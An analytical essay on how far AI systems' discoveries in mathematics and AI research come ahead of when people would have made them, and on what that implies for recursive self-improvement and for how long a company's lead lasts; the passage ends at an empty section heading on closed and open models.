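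Another result concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure for telling whether any given polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such procedure exists for whole-number solutions. The version for fractions stayed open because, as Leech and colleagues explain, nobody could find a suitable formula for picking out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model proved that no procedure exists for fractions either, using an approach that does not need the formula. If most people were stuck on the same step, more people with the same training might have got stuck there too.

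People can miss short arguments as well as long ones. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro found a short proof that settled one of Paul Erdős's questions about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, said the proof belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most elegant proofs. Terence Tao thought the people who had tried the problem had all gone slightly wrong at the first step.

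The October release also contains a proof of a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, whose real parts all lie between 0 and 1, have real part exactly ½. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded only a region at each edge that narrows as the zeros' imaginary parts grow. Leech and colleagues rate the proof's originality as low because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible, although it also includes a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. Yet the mathematician Frank Calegari remarked that no one had imagined proving such a result without the full hypothesis. Making two known methods work together can evidently be the step that everyone has missed. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) credits the 372 results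 with "clever new ideas" that mathematicians could use elsewhere once they understood them.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The full proof, which Alpöge released on 20 November, descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov wanted to limit how many solutions certain equations can have. The trick is to build a polynomial that is zero at every solution, many times over. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats. If it has *m* zeros at each of *N* solutions, then

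*mN* ≤ *d*, so *N* ≤ *d*/*m*,

and a large *m* puts a tight limit on *N*. A polynomial has a repeated zero where its derivative is zero as well. Whole numbers have no derivatives, which is why the method is so hard to carry over to the primes.

The new proof gets a similar effect by chaining theta lifts, an established way to turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over the numbers up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which is a thousand lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge had started from a simpler setting that combined two quite different ideas, one of them new, and steered Claude to a similar setting for the primes. But Alpöge had little mastery of the higher-rank automorphic forms that the later steps needed, and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

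So the proof contains new ideas, but most of its material is known mathematics from an unusually wide area. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. If so, nobody could have found this proof in 1900 or even in 1960, because the mathematics it needs did not exist for most of the 167 years since Riemann's paper.

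*An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, by Zador, compares that proof with four other proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Riemann proof had steps in 12 of 35 fields, and 29% of the links between its steps crossed from one field to another, both the highest figures of the five. Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the steps automatically by file names and contents, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but they agree with what Nuccio said.

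Breadth is a more convincing reason than length to expect AI to find what people would not have, though people do struggle with very long arguments. If each page has a 0.1% chance of containing an error, a 500-page proof has a 61% chance of containing none, but a 10,000-page proof has only a 0.005% chance. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The proof grew to more than 500 pages and, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, was not formally checked until November 2026. When a computer can find each error and an AI can repair it, a longer argument still takes more time but is no longer so likely to fail.

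The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. In *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Landymore (2026) equates this to 60,000 written pages and reports that Alpöge suspected most of it was unnecessary. A version posted five days later had about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent as many, and passed the checks described in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The original length is therefore poor evidence that people could never have found the proof. The greater obstacle was probably that somebody had to know so many fields and suspect that these particular tools could be combined.

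Experts did not think people were close. In August the Fields medallist James Maynard told TechSpot that there was "no pathway" from the approaches behind Claude's result on the zeros to the hypothesis itself. Zador recalls that in October Tao predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. These forecasts were badly wrong about AI, so they may have been wrong about people too. Still, Tao's date allowed for help from AI and referred only to progress, which suggests that people alone would have needed at least a few decades.

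One mathematician, Alessandro Masullo, did think he was close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted Masullo's 940-page draft proof about a year earlier than planned. It was written without AI. Had it been correct, the lead time for the Riemann hypothesis would have been about a year. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

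### Questions that people had already asked

People had already posed all these famous problems, often decades earlier. Solving them shows that AI can answer questions much sooner than people would, but not that it can think of questions people would have missed, which was the hard part for Mendel. AI's early successes also relied heavily on lists of such problems. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes answers to Erdős's problems as AI's greatest mathematical successes up to August 2026.

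Davies (2026), in *mathematics and compounding*, expects progress to fall back to human speed once AI has worked through the problems that mathematicians currently find interesting. Finding new problems is the hardest part of mathematics, and Davies thinks it would be faintly absurd for one company's model to solve a conjecture proposed by another's if no person understood either of them.

This objection limits what the mathematical results can show, but it doesn't shorten their lead times. A proof can come fifty years early even if people wrote down the question in 1859. Solving a hard problem also involves asking smaller questions that nobody has asked. In this case, Claude had to ask whether a chain of √*X* theta lifts could stand in for repeated zeros. A person looking for new research questions does something similar, but without a known theorem to aim at.

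Claude's work on the zeros went a little further. An Anthropic employee had asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed but improved the bound on a related problem along the way. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Axios that this showed AI could do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it". But mathematicians had been trying to improve that bound for decades. Better evidence would be a question that an AI raised by itself and that mathematicians then found worth working on.

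A computer could produce millions of conjectures overnight, but somebody still has to decide which of them matter. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi examined this part of discovery in 2026. In mathematics, people have done most of the choosing so far. OpenAI gave its model the 4,000 problems, and djbinder's ranking depends on what mathematicians mention in their papers. AI could learn to choose well too, perhaps by predicting, before it proves a theorem, whether the result would make many others possible. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the partial Riemann result, for example, and so does at least one later paper, according to Leech and colleagues.

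Philosophers disagree about whether to call any of this discovery by AI. Elinor Clark and Khosrowi argued in *Decentring the Discoverer* (2022) that we should recognise the contributions of everyone and everything involved in a discovery, including AI, instead of looking for one agent who made it. This fits the Riemann proof well, since Alpöge and Claude each supplied steps that the other had not. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede take the stricter view that a proof must be something people can share and understand. On that view, mathematicians don't yet have a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though they know it is true.

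How well people understand a result affects when others can use it, although who gets credit has no bearing on lead time. McBurnett reports that Kevin Buzzard, an expert on formal proofs, said of the Riemann hypothesis that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians can use the theorem at once because many earlier papers had assumed it. To use the methods elsewhere, they or their AI systems must first extract the ideas from the code, which Aaronson expects to take years. Mathematicians already know that the result matters, unlike Mendel's first readers, so the delay should be much shorter than it was for Mendel's work.

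### Models that know only the past

We could measure lead times more directly by training a model only on texts from before a certain date and asking it for discoveries that people made later. Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues did a simple version of this in *Unsupervised Word Embeddings Capture Latent Knowledge from Materials Science Literature* (2019). They trained models on abstracts published before various past dates, and used each model to pick 50 materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics, which turn heat into electricity. On average, these materials were eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years.

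So past papers contained clues to later discoveries. But this test can't identify a discovery that people would have missed, because it counts a prediction as successful only if people later studied the material. An excellent material that everyone ignored would count as a failure. Sourati and Evans improved their predictions by up to 400% by taking account of where scientists were working, so a model can score well on such tests partly by predicting scientists' behaviour. Confirming an idea that people neglected requires an experiment, a simulation or a proof.

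Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much harder test, which is to train a model on what people knew up to about 1911 and see whether it can come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. By 1911 Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and the necessary geometry and the puzzle of Mercury's orbit were in print. A model that succeeded would have done only the last few years of Einstein's work, though he had hardly any rivals in those years.

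The experiment would be more informative if researchers repeated it with earlier and earlier cutoff dates. If a model could find general relativity from texts up to 1911 but not from those up to 1900, something people learned in between was probably a prerequisite. If it succeeded with texts up to 1890, the theory had been ripe for at least 25 years when Einstein found it. Researchers could do the same for Shannon's theorem and Mendel's laws to reduce the guesswork about how long discoveries had been ripe.

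A failure would be much harder to interpret. People had written far less by 1911, and researchers can train only on what survives in digital form. Researchers in Zurich and Cologne trained Ranke-4B, a family of models, on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of historical text. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion, nearly 200 times as many. Modern models also learn to reason partly from recent mathematics and computer code, so removing everything after 1911 makes a model less capable as well as less informed.

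A success could also mislead, because the answer may have leaked to the model. A scanned book from 1905 may contain a later editor's footnote, and a physicist who knows the answer can easily give it away through the questions they ask. Open problems avoid the first difficulty, since there is no published solution for a model to have read. But once AI has solved one, nobody can find out when people would have solved it.

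## What this implies for how fast AI could speed up its own development

Discoveries about AI are unusual because they can produce more researchers. If a new method lets a company run the same model on half as many chips, the company can run twice as many automated researchers on the chips it has, which may then find the next method sooner. Whether progress keeps speeding up or slows down depends on how much the extra researchers add and how quickly the remaining discoveries get harder.

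### The growth equation

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a model to the same level of capability. The growth rate of *A* is

*c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β),

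where *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. λ is the percentage rise in discoveries from 1% more effort, and β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If effort stays the same while *A* doubles, the growth rate falls to 2^(−β) of what it was, or 57% when β is 0.8.

If AI supplies the research effort, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes *c* · *A*^(λ−β). If λ is greater than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. If λ is smaller, progress continues but slows down.

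Counts of duplicate discoveries gave a λ of 0.62 for major inventions and 0.97 for protein structures. The table shows how long ten doublings of efficiency would take at each value if the first took six months. At a constant growth rate, all ten would take five years.

| β | λ = 0.62 | λ = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Speeds up: 3.5 years | Speeds up: 1.7 years |
| 0.8 | Slows down: 9.3 years | Speeds up: 3.1 years |
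| 1.1 | Slows down: 34 years | Slows down: 7.8 years |

If λ is 0.97 and β is 0.8, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity after four and a half years. That can't happen, so λ would have to fall or β rise at some point, but we can't work out when from the equation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish an "intelligence explosion", in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, from a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI speeds up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. A self-sustaining acceleration can last for a few years and then stop.

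Estimates of β vary enormously. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), taking λ as 1, put it at about 0.2 for computer chips and 3.1 for the US economy as a whole. For AI software, it is easier to estimate the ratio of λ to β than either number alone. Growth is steady when *R*^λ rises as fast as *A*^β, and in that case

λ/β = growth rate of *A* / growth rate of *R*.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. If research effort doubled every year over that period, λ/β is about 1.35, which meets the condition for acceleration, but if effort tripled every year, λ/β is 0.85, which is too low. In a 2025 forecast, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for λ/β, with a middle value of 1.2, just above the threshold.

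This limits what we can learn about takeoff from λ. If λ in AI research were 0.97 instead of 0.62, the same history would imply a β about 1.6 times as high, so the ratio of λ to β wouldn't change. λ matters more for a sudden rise in effort. Until ideas became harder to find, ten times the effort would make software progress 4.2 times as fast with a λ of 0.62, and 9.3 times as fast with a λ of 0.97.

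*R* may also rise more slowly than *A*, because copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems and because research needs other inputs besides researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that the feedback could still overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole feedback loop. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and calculated that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimated, from reports of how much AI helps engineers, that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

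The loop is therefore probably still too weak to sustain itself, but the 9% is a rough estimate and has been rising. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Progress can also accelerate without a self-sustaining loop, because companies keep buying chips and hiring people.

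The equation assumes that each improvement helps research immediately. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay between an improvement and the faster research it produces. Suppose each generation of models makes research 20% faster. After a year, research would be 1.7 times as fast if each generation takes four months to train and put to use, and three times as fast if it takes two months.

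### Running out of ripe ideas

The growth equation treats ideas as getting harder smoothly. Ripe ideas might instead run out until new prerequisites arrive. Let *S* be the number of ripe ideas that nobody has found, *p* the number that become ripe each year, and *h* the yearly rate at which researchers find each one. Then

change in *S* per year = *p* − *hS*.

Suppose 100 ideas become ripe each year and *h* is 0.5, so that an idea waits two years on average. The stock of ripe ideas that nobody has found yet settles at 200, and researchers find 100 ideas a year. If automated researchers then raise *h* tenfold, the average wait falls to ten weeks. Researchers find 279 ideas in the first year as they work through the backlog, and 101 in the second. After that they find 100 a year, as before, because they can't keep finding ideas faster than new ones become ripe.

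In this example, an enormous increase in research effort adds less than two years' worth of discoveries. The example assumes that new ideas become ripe only for outside reasons, such as better chips, but discoveries also make other discoveries possible. Suppose each one makes *q* more ideas ripe on average. If *q* is 0.5 and outside causes supply the other 50 ideas a year, the same tenfold increase yields 430 discoveries in the first year and 127 in the second. This doubles the total number of extra discoveries, but the rate still falls back to 100 a year afterwards.

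If *q* is above 1, the burst doesn't end, because each discovery more than replaces itself. The number of discoveries eventually grows by a fraction (*q* − 1)*h* each year. With a *q* of 1.1, that is 5% a year before the increase in effort and 50% a year after it. So whether AI research produces its own prerequisites matters a great deal.

Automated research clearly produces some of the things that new discoveries depend on. Automated researchers can write the software for experiments, and a better model is itself something new to experiment on. More efficient software also lets a company train a model of a given capability on fewer chips. That doesn't help with ideas that researchers have to test on the largest models, because those models grow as fast as the budget allows.

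Data may be the most important case. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of the published methods and public datasets of 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, and newer methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. In 2019, the standard public dataset held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, developers were taking text from the whole internet and training a separate model to predict which text would help.

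Automated researchers could probably have done much of that work faster, since they can filter a dataset in a thousand ways and measure which works best. But people took decades to write the text on the internet, and filtering a fixed set of text can't keep improving it forever. AI can write more text, and the laboratories already train on it. Patel and Han did not test how well this text replaces human text. If it works well, AI research produces one of its own main prerequisites. If it doesn't, they expect a stall in the main source of progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

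### Whether AI methods wait for thought or computing power

Some useful AI methods needed only someone to think of them. METR (2026) studied a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. One entry introduced Muon, a way of adjusting a model's parameters during training that developers later used for far larger models, including Kimi K2. By April 2026, AI agents had been credited with four recent entries, although METR cautions that the agents may have learned relevant ideas from public code.

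In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue that the largest gains in AI training efficiency depended on computing power. An earlier study estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period from small models one at a time, they could explain less than a tenfold gain, and estimated that other innovations contributed less than another tenfold.

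Most of the rest came from one change, replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with computing power. For instance, if a new method is twice as efficient as an older one in a small experiment, and its advantage grows with the fifth root of computing power, it will be about 32 times as efficient with a million times the computing power.

If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from a few old ideas becoming more valuable as companies bought more chips. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would not get that benefit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also warns that estimates of software progress may not measure what people thought they did. Most estimates are several-fold a year, but changing their assumptions could alter some of them by almost a factor of ten.

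Patel and Han's results fit this account. If the gains from data and methods multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than most estimates for larger models. Patel and Han add that better methods may have been valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. When a run gets bigger, training can become unstable or memory can run out. Researchers have to fix this before they can use more chips, but they have little reason to look for the fix until the problem appears.

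But Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's growing advantage in fairly small experiments that compared models of several sizes, and automated researchers could look for new methods in the same way. Companies also now have the chips they lacked in 2017, when Google researchers published the transformer. If someone found an equally good replacement for it today, companies could use most of its advantage immediately.

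Work by the startup Magic provides some evidence that better ideas can substitute for more chips. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open Chinese model, with about a fiftieth of the computing power, for roughly $500,000. A company without a large cluster therefore found gains that would otherwise have taken years of buying chips. Some of its methods may duplicate ones that OpenAI or Anthropic already use in secret, in which case Magic has mostly caught up with the frontier rather than advanced it.

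Economists have asked whether computing power and researchers are substitutes or complements in AI research. If they are substitutes, a company with more researchers can make do with fewer experiments. If they are complements, extra researchers soon run short of computing power for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, the two were substitutes. They were complements when Whitfill and Wu accounted for the growing size of the largest AI models, which means a realistic experiment needs more computing power.

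We can't determine which model is right from four companies over ten years, and the answer may differ between kinds of research. For example, researchers can test a better way to filter data on a small model, but they probably can't do the same for a method of keeping a training run stable across 100,000 chips.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These claims are compatible if finding a good algorithm takes far more computing power than using it once. In that case, a company could speed up its research by choosing its experiments better.

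### The evidence from 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that this ability underlies most of what AI systems can do. The measure is log-perplexity, or loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.91 means the geometric mean of those probabilities is about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 means it is about 47%.

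*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to a model's size and training, would suggest a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power than the one before.

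The sevenfold speedup in OpenAI's chart does not mean that AI has made research seven times faster. As Raschka notes, the chart plots loss against date rather than computing power, so it can't separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss had barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The baseline is therefore an unusually slow period for pretraining, when OpenAI was making progress by other means.

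In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition together. The company could then apply all that human work at once, on chips it had not been using fully. Spread over those two years as well as the nine months since February 2026, the fall in loss comes to about 0.06 a year. That is still faster than before, but explaining it doesn't require any contribution from automated researchers.

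The explanation plausibly accounts for the break. If it is right, the rapid fall should end once OpenAI has worked through the backlog, so another year of data would test it. Mowshowitz also reports worries about the measurement, including how little text OpenAI used and a change in how its models split text into tokens. The token change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it is unlikely to explain a break in 2026.

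Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note on why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broader capability indices did not. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Pretraining loss also leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

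Reinforcement learning had already caused a sudden speed-up in AI progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and that the rate was fairly steady before and after each change. If AI were steadily speeding up its own development, we would expect the rate to keep rising. One doubling at each company looks more like the effect of a single good idea that reached Anthropic later.

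However, small changes in loss can matter a lot. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), OpenAI's models began to show transformative ability in mathematics and hacking when loss fell below 0.8, and produced a run of results on open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki thinks another sudden change could come between 0.68 and 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the recent pace, compared with more than three years at the old pace. Pachocki expects AI could bring an avalanche of discoveries in deep learning around 2027, much as it did in mathematics.

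Unlike proofs, though, new training methods need experiments, so the most relevant evidence is about how well AI chooses which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The study then compared how much computing power the models and 24 human experts needed to reach the same score.

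The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task, at about a thirtieth of the average cost. The uncertainty is wide, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. If the same 2.3-fold gain held across a laboratory's research, the laboratory would get as much from its chips as if it had 2.3 times as many. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before. A laboratory that is short of chips could therefore gain a lot from automated researchers, even if computing power and researchers are complements.

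But the models' final scores showed no such break and kept doubling about every fourteen months. The models reached a given result sooner but didn't end up much further ahead than the old trend predicted. We would expect this if better experiments mainly bring forward results that experts would have reached anyway, though a fixed budget on a fixed problem also limits how far anyone can get.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better, and compared their answers with those of experienced researchers. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for a coin toss. People don't always recognise the best proposals either, so a model could disagree with them and be right. But if models are poor at this, human judgment could become the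 bottleneck for companies as everything else gets faster.

AI already does much of the work inside the companies. Huxiu reports that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents could finish alone rose from 23% to 46%. Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. From this, Thomas Kwa infers that coding agents have at least doubled what each researcher can do, according to METR's *Notes*. In the growth equation, doubling effort would make software progress 1.5 times as fast with a λ of 0.62, or almost twice as fast with 0.97, if chips didn't hold it back. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI taking on a growing share of the work, but not yet a system that can design its own successor.

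### A burst, an acceleration or a series of jumps

If AI mainly brings forward discoveries that people were about to make, we should expect a burst of progress. Automated researchers would quickly test the many ideas that people had written down but never had time to try, and progress would then slow towards the rate at which chips, data and other prerequisites arrive. That rate could still be high, since companies are spending heavily on chips, and the burst could bring several years of progress in one year.

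Steady acceleration requires λ to stay above β and AI research to keep producing its own prerequisites, and it could still be slow. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) describes an economic model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which automation eventually accelerates growth, but output is only 4% above its old path after twenty years and 19% above after forty, because the tasks that people still do limit the rest. That model covers the whole economy, where most work is much harder to automate than AI research, so it is a better guide to AI's economic effects than to progress inside an AI laboratory.

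If instead AI makes discoveries that people would have missed for decades, progress could come in irregular jumps. A single replacement for the transformer might advance AI more than a thousand small improvements would, and nobody could predict when it would come.

The history of other technologies suggests that very large jumps happen but are uncommon. *Historic trends in light intensity* is part of an AI Impacts investigation of nearly forty trends, which found ten jumps that each brought more than a century of progress at once. The researchers included some trends in which people already suspected a jump, so a typical set of technologies would probably have fewer. Most of the trends also ran for decades or centuries, so the chance of such a jump in any particular year was small.

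The brightness of artificial light is one of the clearest cases of a sudden jump. During the Second World War, Manhattan Project scientists surrounded explosives with argon gas to make flashes for high-speed photography. The flashes represented about a thousand years of progress in brightness at the earlier rate. That rate was only about 0.4% a year, so a thousand years of progress was roughly a fiftyfold improvement. AI software improves several-fold every year, so a fiftyfold jump would put it only a few years ahead.

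AI Impacts also suggests that jumps may be rarer in things many people are trying to improve. Before the war, hardly anyone had wanted the brightest possible flash enough to use explosives. A jump of that size is less likely in AI efficiency, because thousands of people are working on it and will have found many of the easy gains. The laser is perhaps a better comparison, because it shows that one invention can start a much faster trend without a large immediate jump. After it first worked in 1960, the brightest light doubled in intensity about every four months for fifteen years.

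These possibilities predict different things that outsiders could observe, if companies published the data.

| | Burst that levels off | Steady acceleration | Irregular jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency with a fixed number of chips | Rises fast, then slows | Each doubling takes less time than the last | Changes little between a few large gains |
| Where new methods come from | Mostly ideas that people had already proposed | Increasingly from AI's own recent discoveries | Distant fields or long-neglected ideas |
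| Effect of more chips or data | Progress picks up again | Progress gets faster, but would accelerate anyway | Little effect on when the next jump comes |

The most useful single figure would be the loss a company can reach with a fixed amount of training compute, updated every few months. If it kept falling faster after 2027, when OpenAI should have used up its backlog of human research, the case for steady acceleration would become much stronger. Companies would also need to report how much compute they used for experiments, since buying more chips could also make the loss fall faster.

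Researchers could test whether AI is making discoveries that people had missed by trying its new methods under old conditions, as Patel and Han did with human ones. Suppose an AI finds a training method in 2027 that works well with the chips, data and budgets of 2019. That method was ripe for at least eight years while thousands of well-paid researchers failed to find it. If most of AI's methods were like that, there would probably be many more left to find. If most of them worked only with the chips and data of 2027, automated researchers would be finding ideas almost as soon as they became ripe, and faster progress would depend on more chips and data.

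## What this implies for how long a lead in AI lasts

A secret discovery gives its developer a lead until a rival makes the same discovery or obtains it some other way. That may take only months if the groundwork for the discovery was already in place and rivals were working on it, but decades if nobody else was close.

Most capabilities depend on several discoveries, and rivals catch up only when they have all the essential ones. Suppose an AI system depends on ten ripe discoveries, and rivals need six months on average to make each. If they work on all ten at once, they will need about eighteen months on average, because the slowest of ten searches usually takes much longer than a typical one. If each discovery requires the one before, they will need five years on average. A company can therefore have a fairly long lead even if none of its discoveries was far ahead of its time, unless rivals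 find a different way to build the same thing.

### Four ways a capability spreads

Rivals can get a method without rediscovering it, by copying it from a publication or hiring someone who knows it. Just learning that something is possible helps them, because they then know it is worth paying to look for. They can also use the leader's model, for example by training their own model on its answers, asking it to help with their research, or stealing its weights (the numbers that training produces).

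The lead ends as soon as a rival succeeds by any of these routes. The table compares a ripe discovery, which rivals would make independently after six months on average, with a distant one, which would take them fifty years. It assumes that copying, where possible, takes two years on average, and that the chance of success by each route stays constant over time.

| | Average lead if rivals can copy | Average lead if they can't |
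|---|---|---|
| Ripe discovery | 5 months | 6 months |
| Distant discovery | 23 months | 50 years |

Secrecy adds about a month to the lead from the ripe discovery and 48 years to the lead from the distant one. If copying took only four months, the lead from the distant discovery would also be about four months. A short gap between a leader and its rivals is therefore good evidence that capabilities spread quickly but weak evidence that rivals were about to make the same discoveries themselves.

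News that something is possible may help most with distant discoveries, which are often held up because nobody is looking for them, as was the case at GCHQ before Ellis's proof.

### Backpropagation and reasoning models

Researchers have invented backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, several times. Training means adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its errors, and backpropagation calculates how much the error would change if each parameter changed slightly. It runs the network forward, measures the error, and works back from the output. If *g*ᵢ is how fast the error changes with some value *v*ᵢ inside the network, then

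*g*ᵢ = Σⱼ *g*ⱼ · ∂*v*ⱼ/∂*v*ᵢ,

where the sum covers every later value *v*ⱼ that depends directly on *v*ᵢ. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains that one backward pass gives the answer for every parameter, typically at two or three times the cost of running the network once. Working forward instead would take a separate pass for each parameter, or a million passes for a network with a million parameters.

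Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, traces backpropagation to control theorists in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa described an efficient general version in a 1970 master's thesis that didn't mention neural networks. Paul Werbos set out the method in 1974, David Parker and Yann LeCun each published related work in 1985, and David Rumelhart and colleagues made it famous in 1986. Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making the discovery themselves, and hardly anyone appreciated Werbos's work until Parker found it.

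Backpropagation, like the maser, was possible for a long time before several people reached it almost together. If Werbos had kept it secret in 1974, he might have had it to himself for about eleven years, but he could have done little with it on the computers of the time. Someone who kept it secret in 1985, when computers were becoming fast enough to make it useful, would probably have had it to themselves for a year or two at most.

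Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It hid the full reasoning from users and did not publish its training method. 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with its weights and a paper on its training method. Moonshot, another Chinese company, published its own method the same week.

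DeepSeek began with an experimental model, R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek gave a base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded correct answers in the right format, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its writing was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 itself, first on thousands of examples of readable reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek next had the model generate many answers, trained it on the best of them along with other material, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

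The method was probably ready to be discovered. DeepSeek had published the reinforcement learning algorithm it used seven months before o1 appeared, and both it and Moonshot found that fairly simple rewards were enough. But neither company worked independently of OpenAI, which had shown that long reasoning was worth the extra computation and had said that it used reinforcement learning. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, though DeepSeek denied copying their reasoning. The 130 days therefore measure how long DeepSeek took to catch up once o1 existed, and it might have taken much longer without o1.

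### The gap between closed and open models

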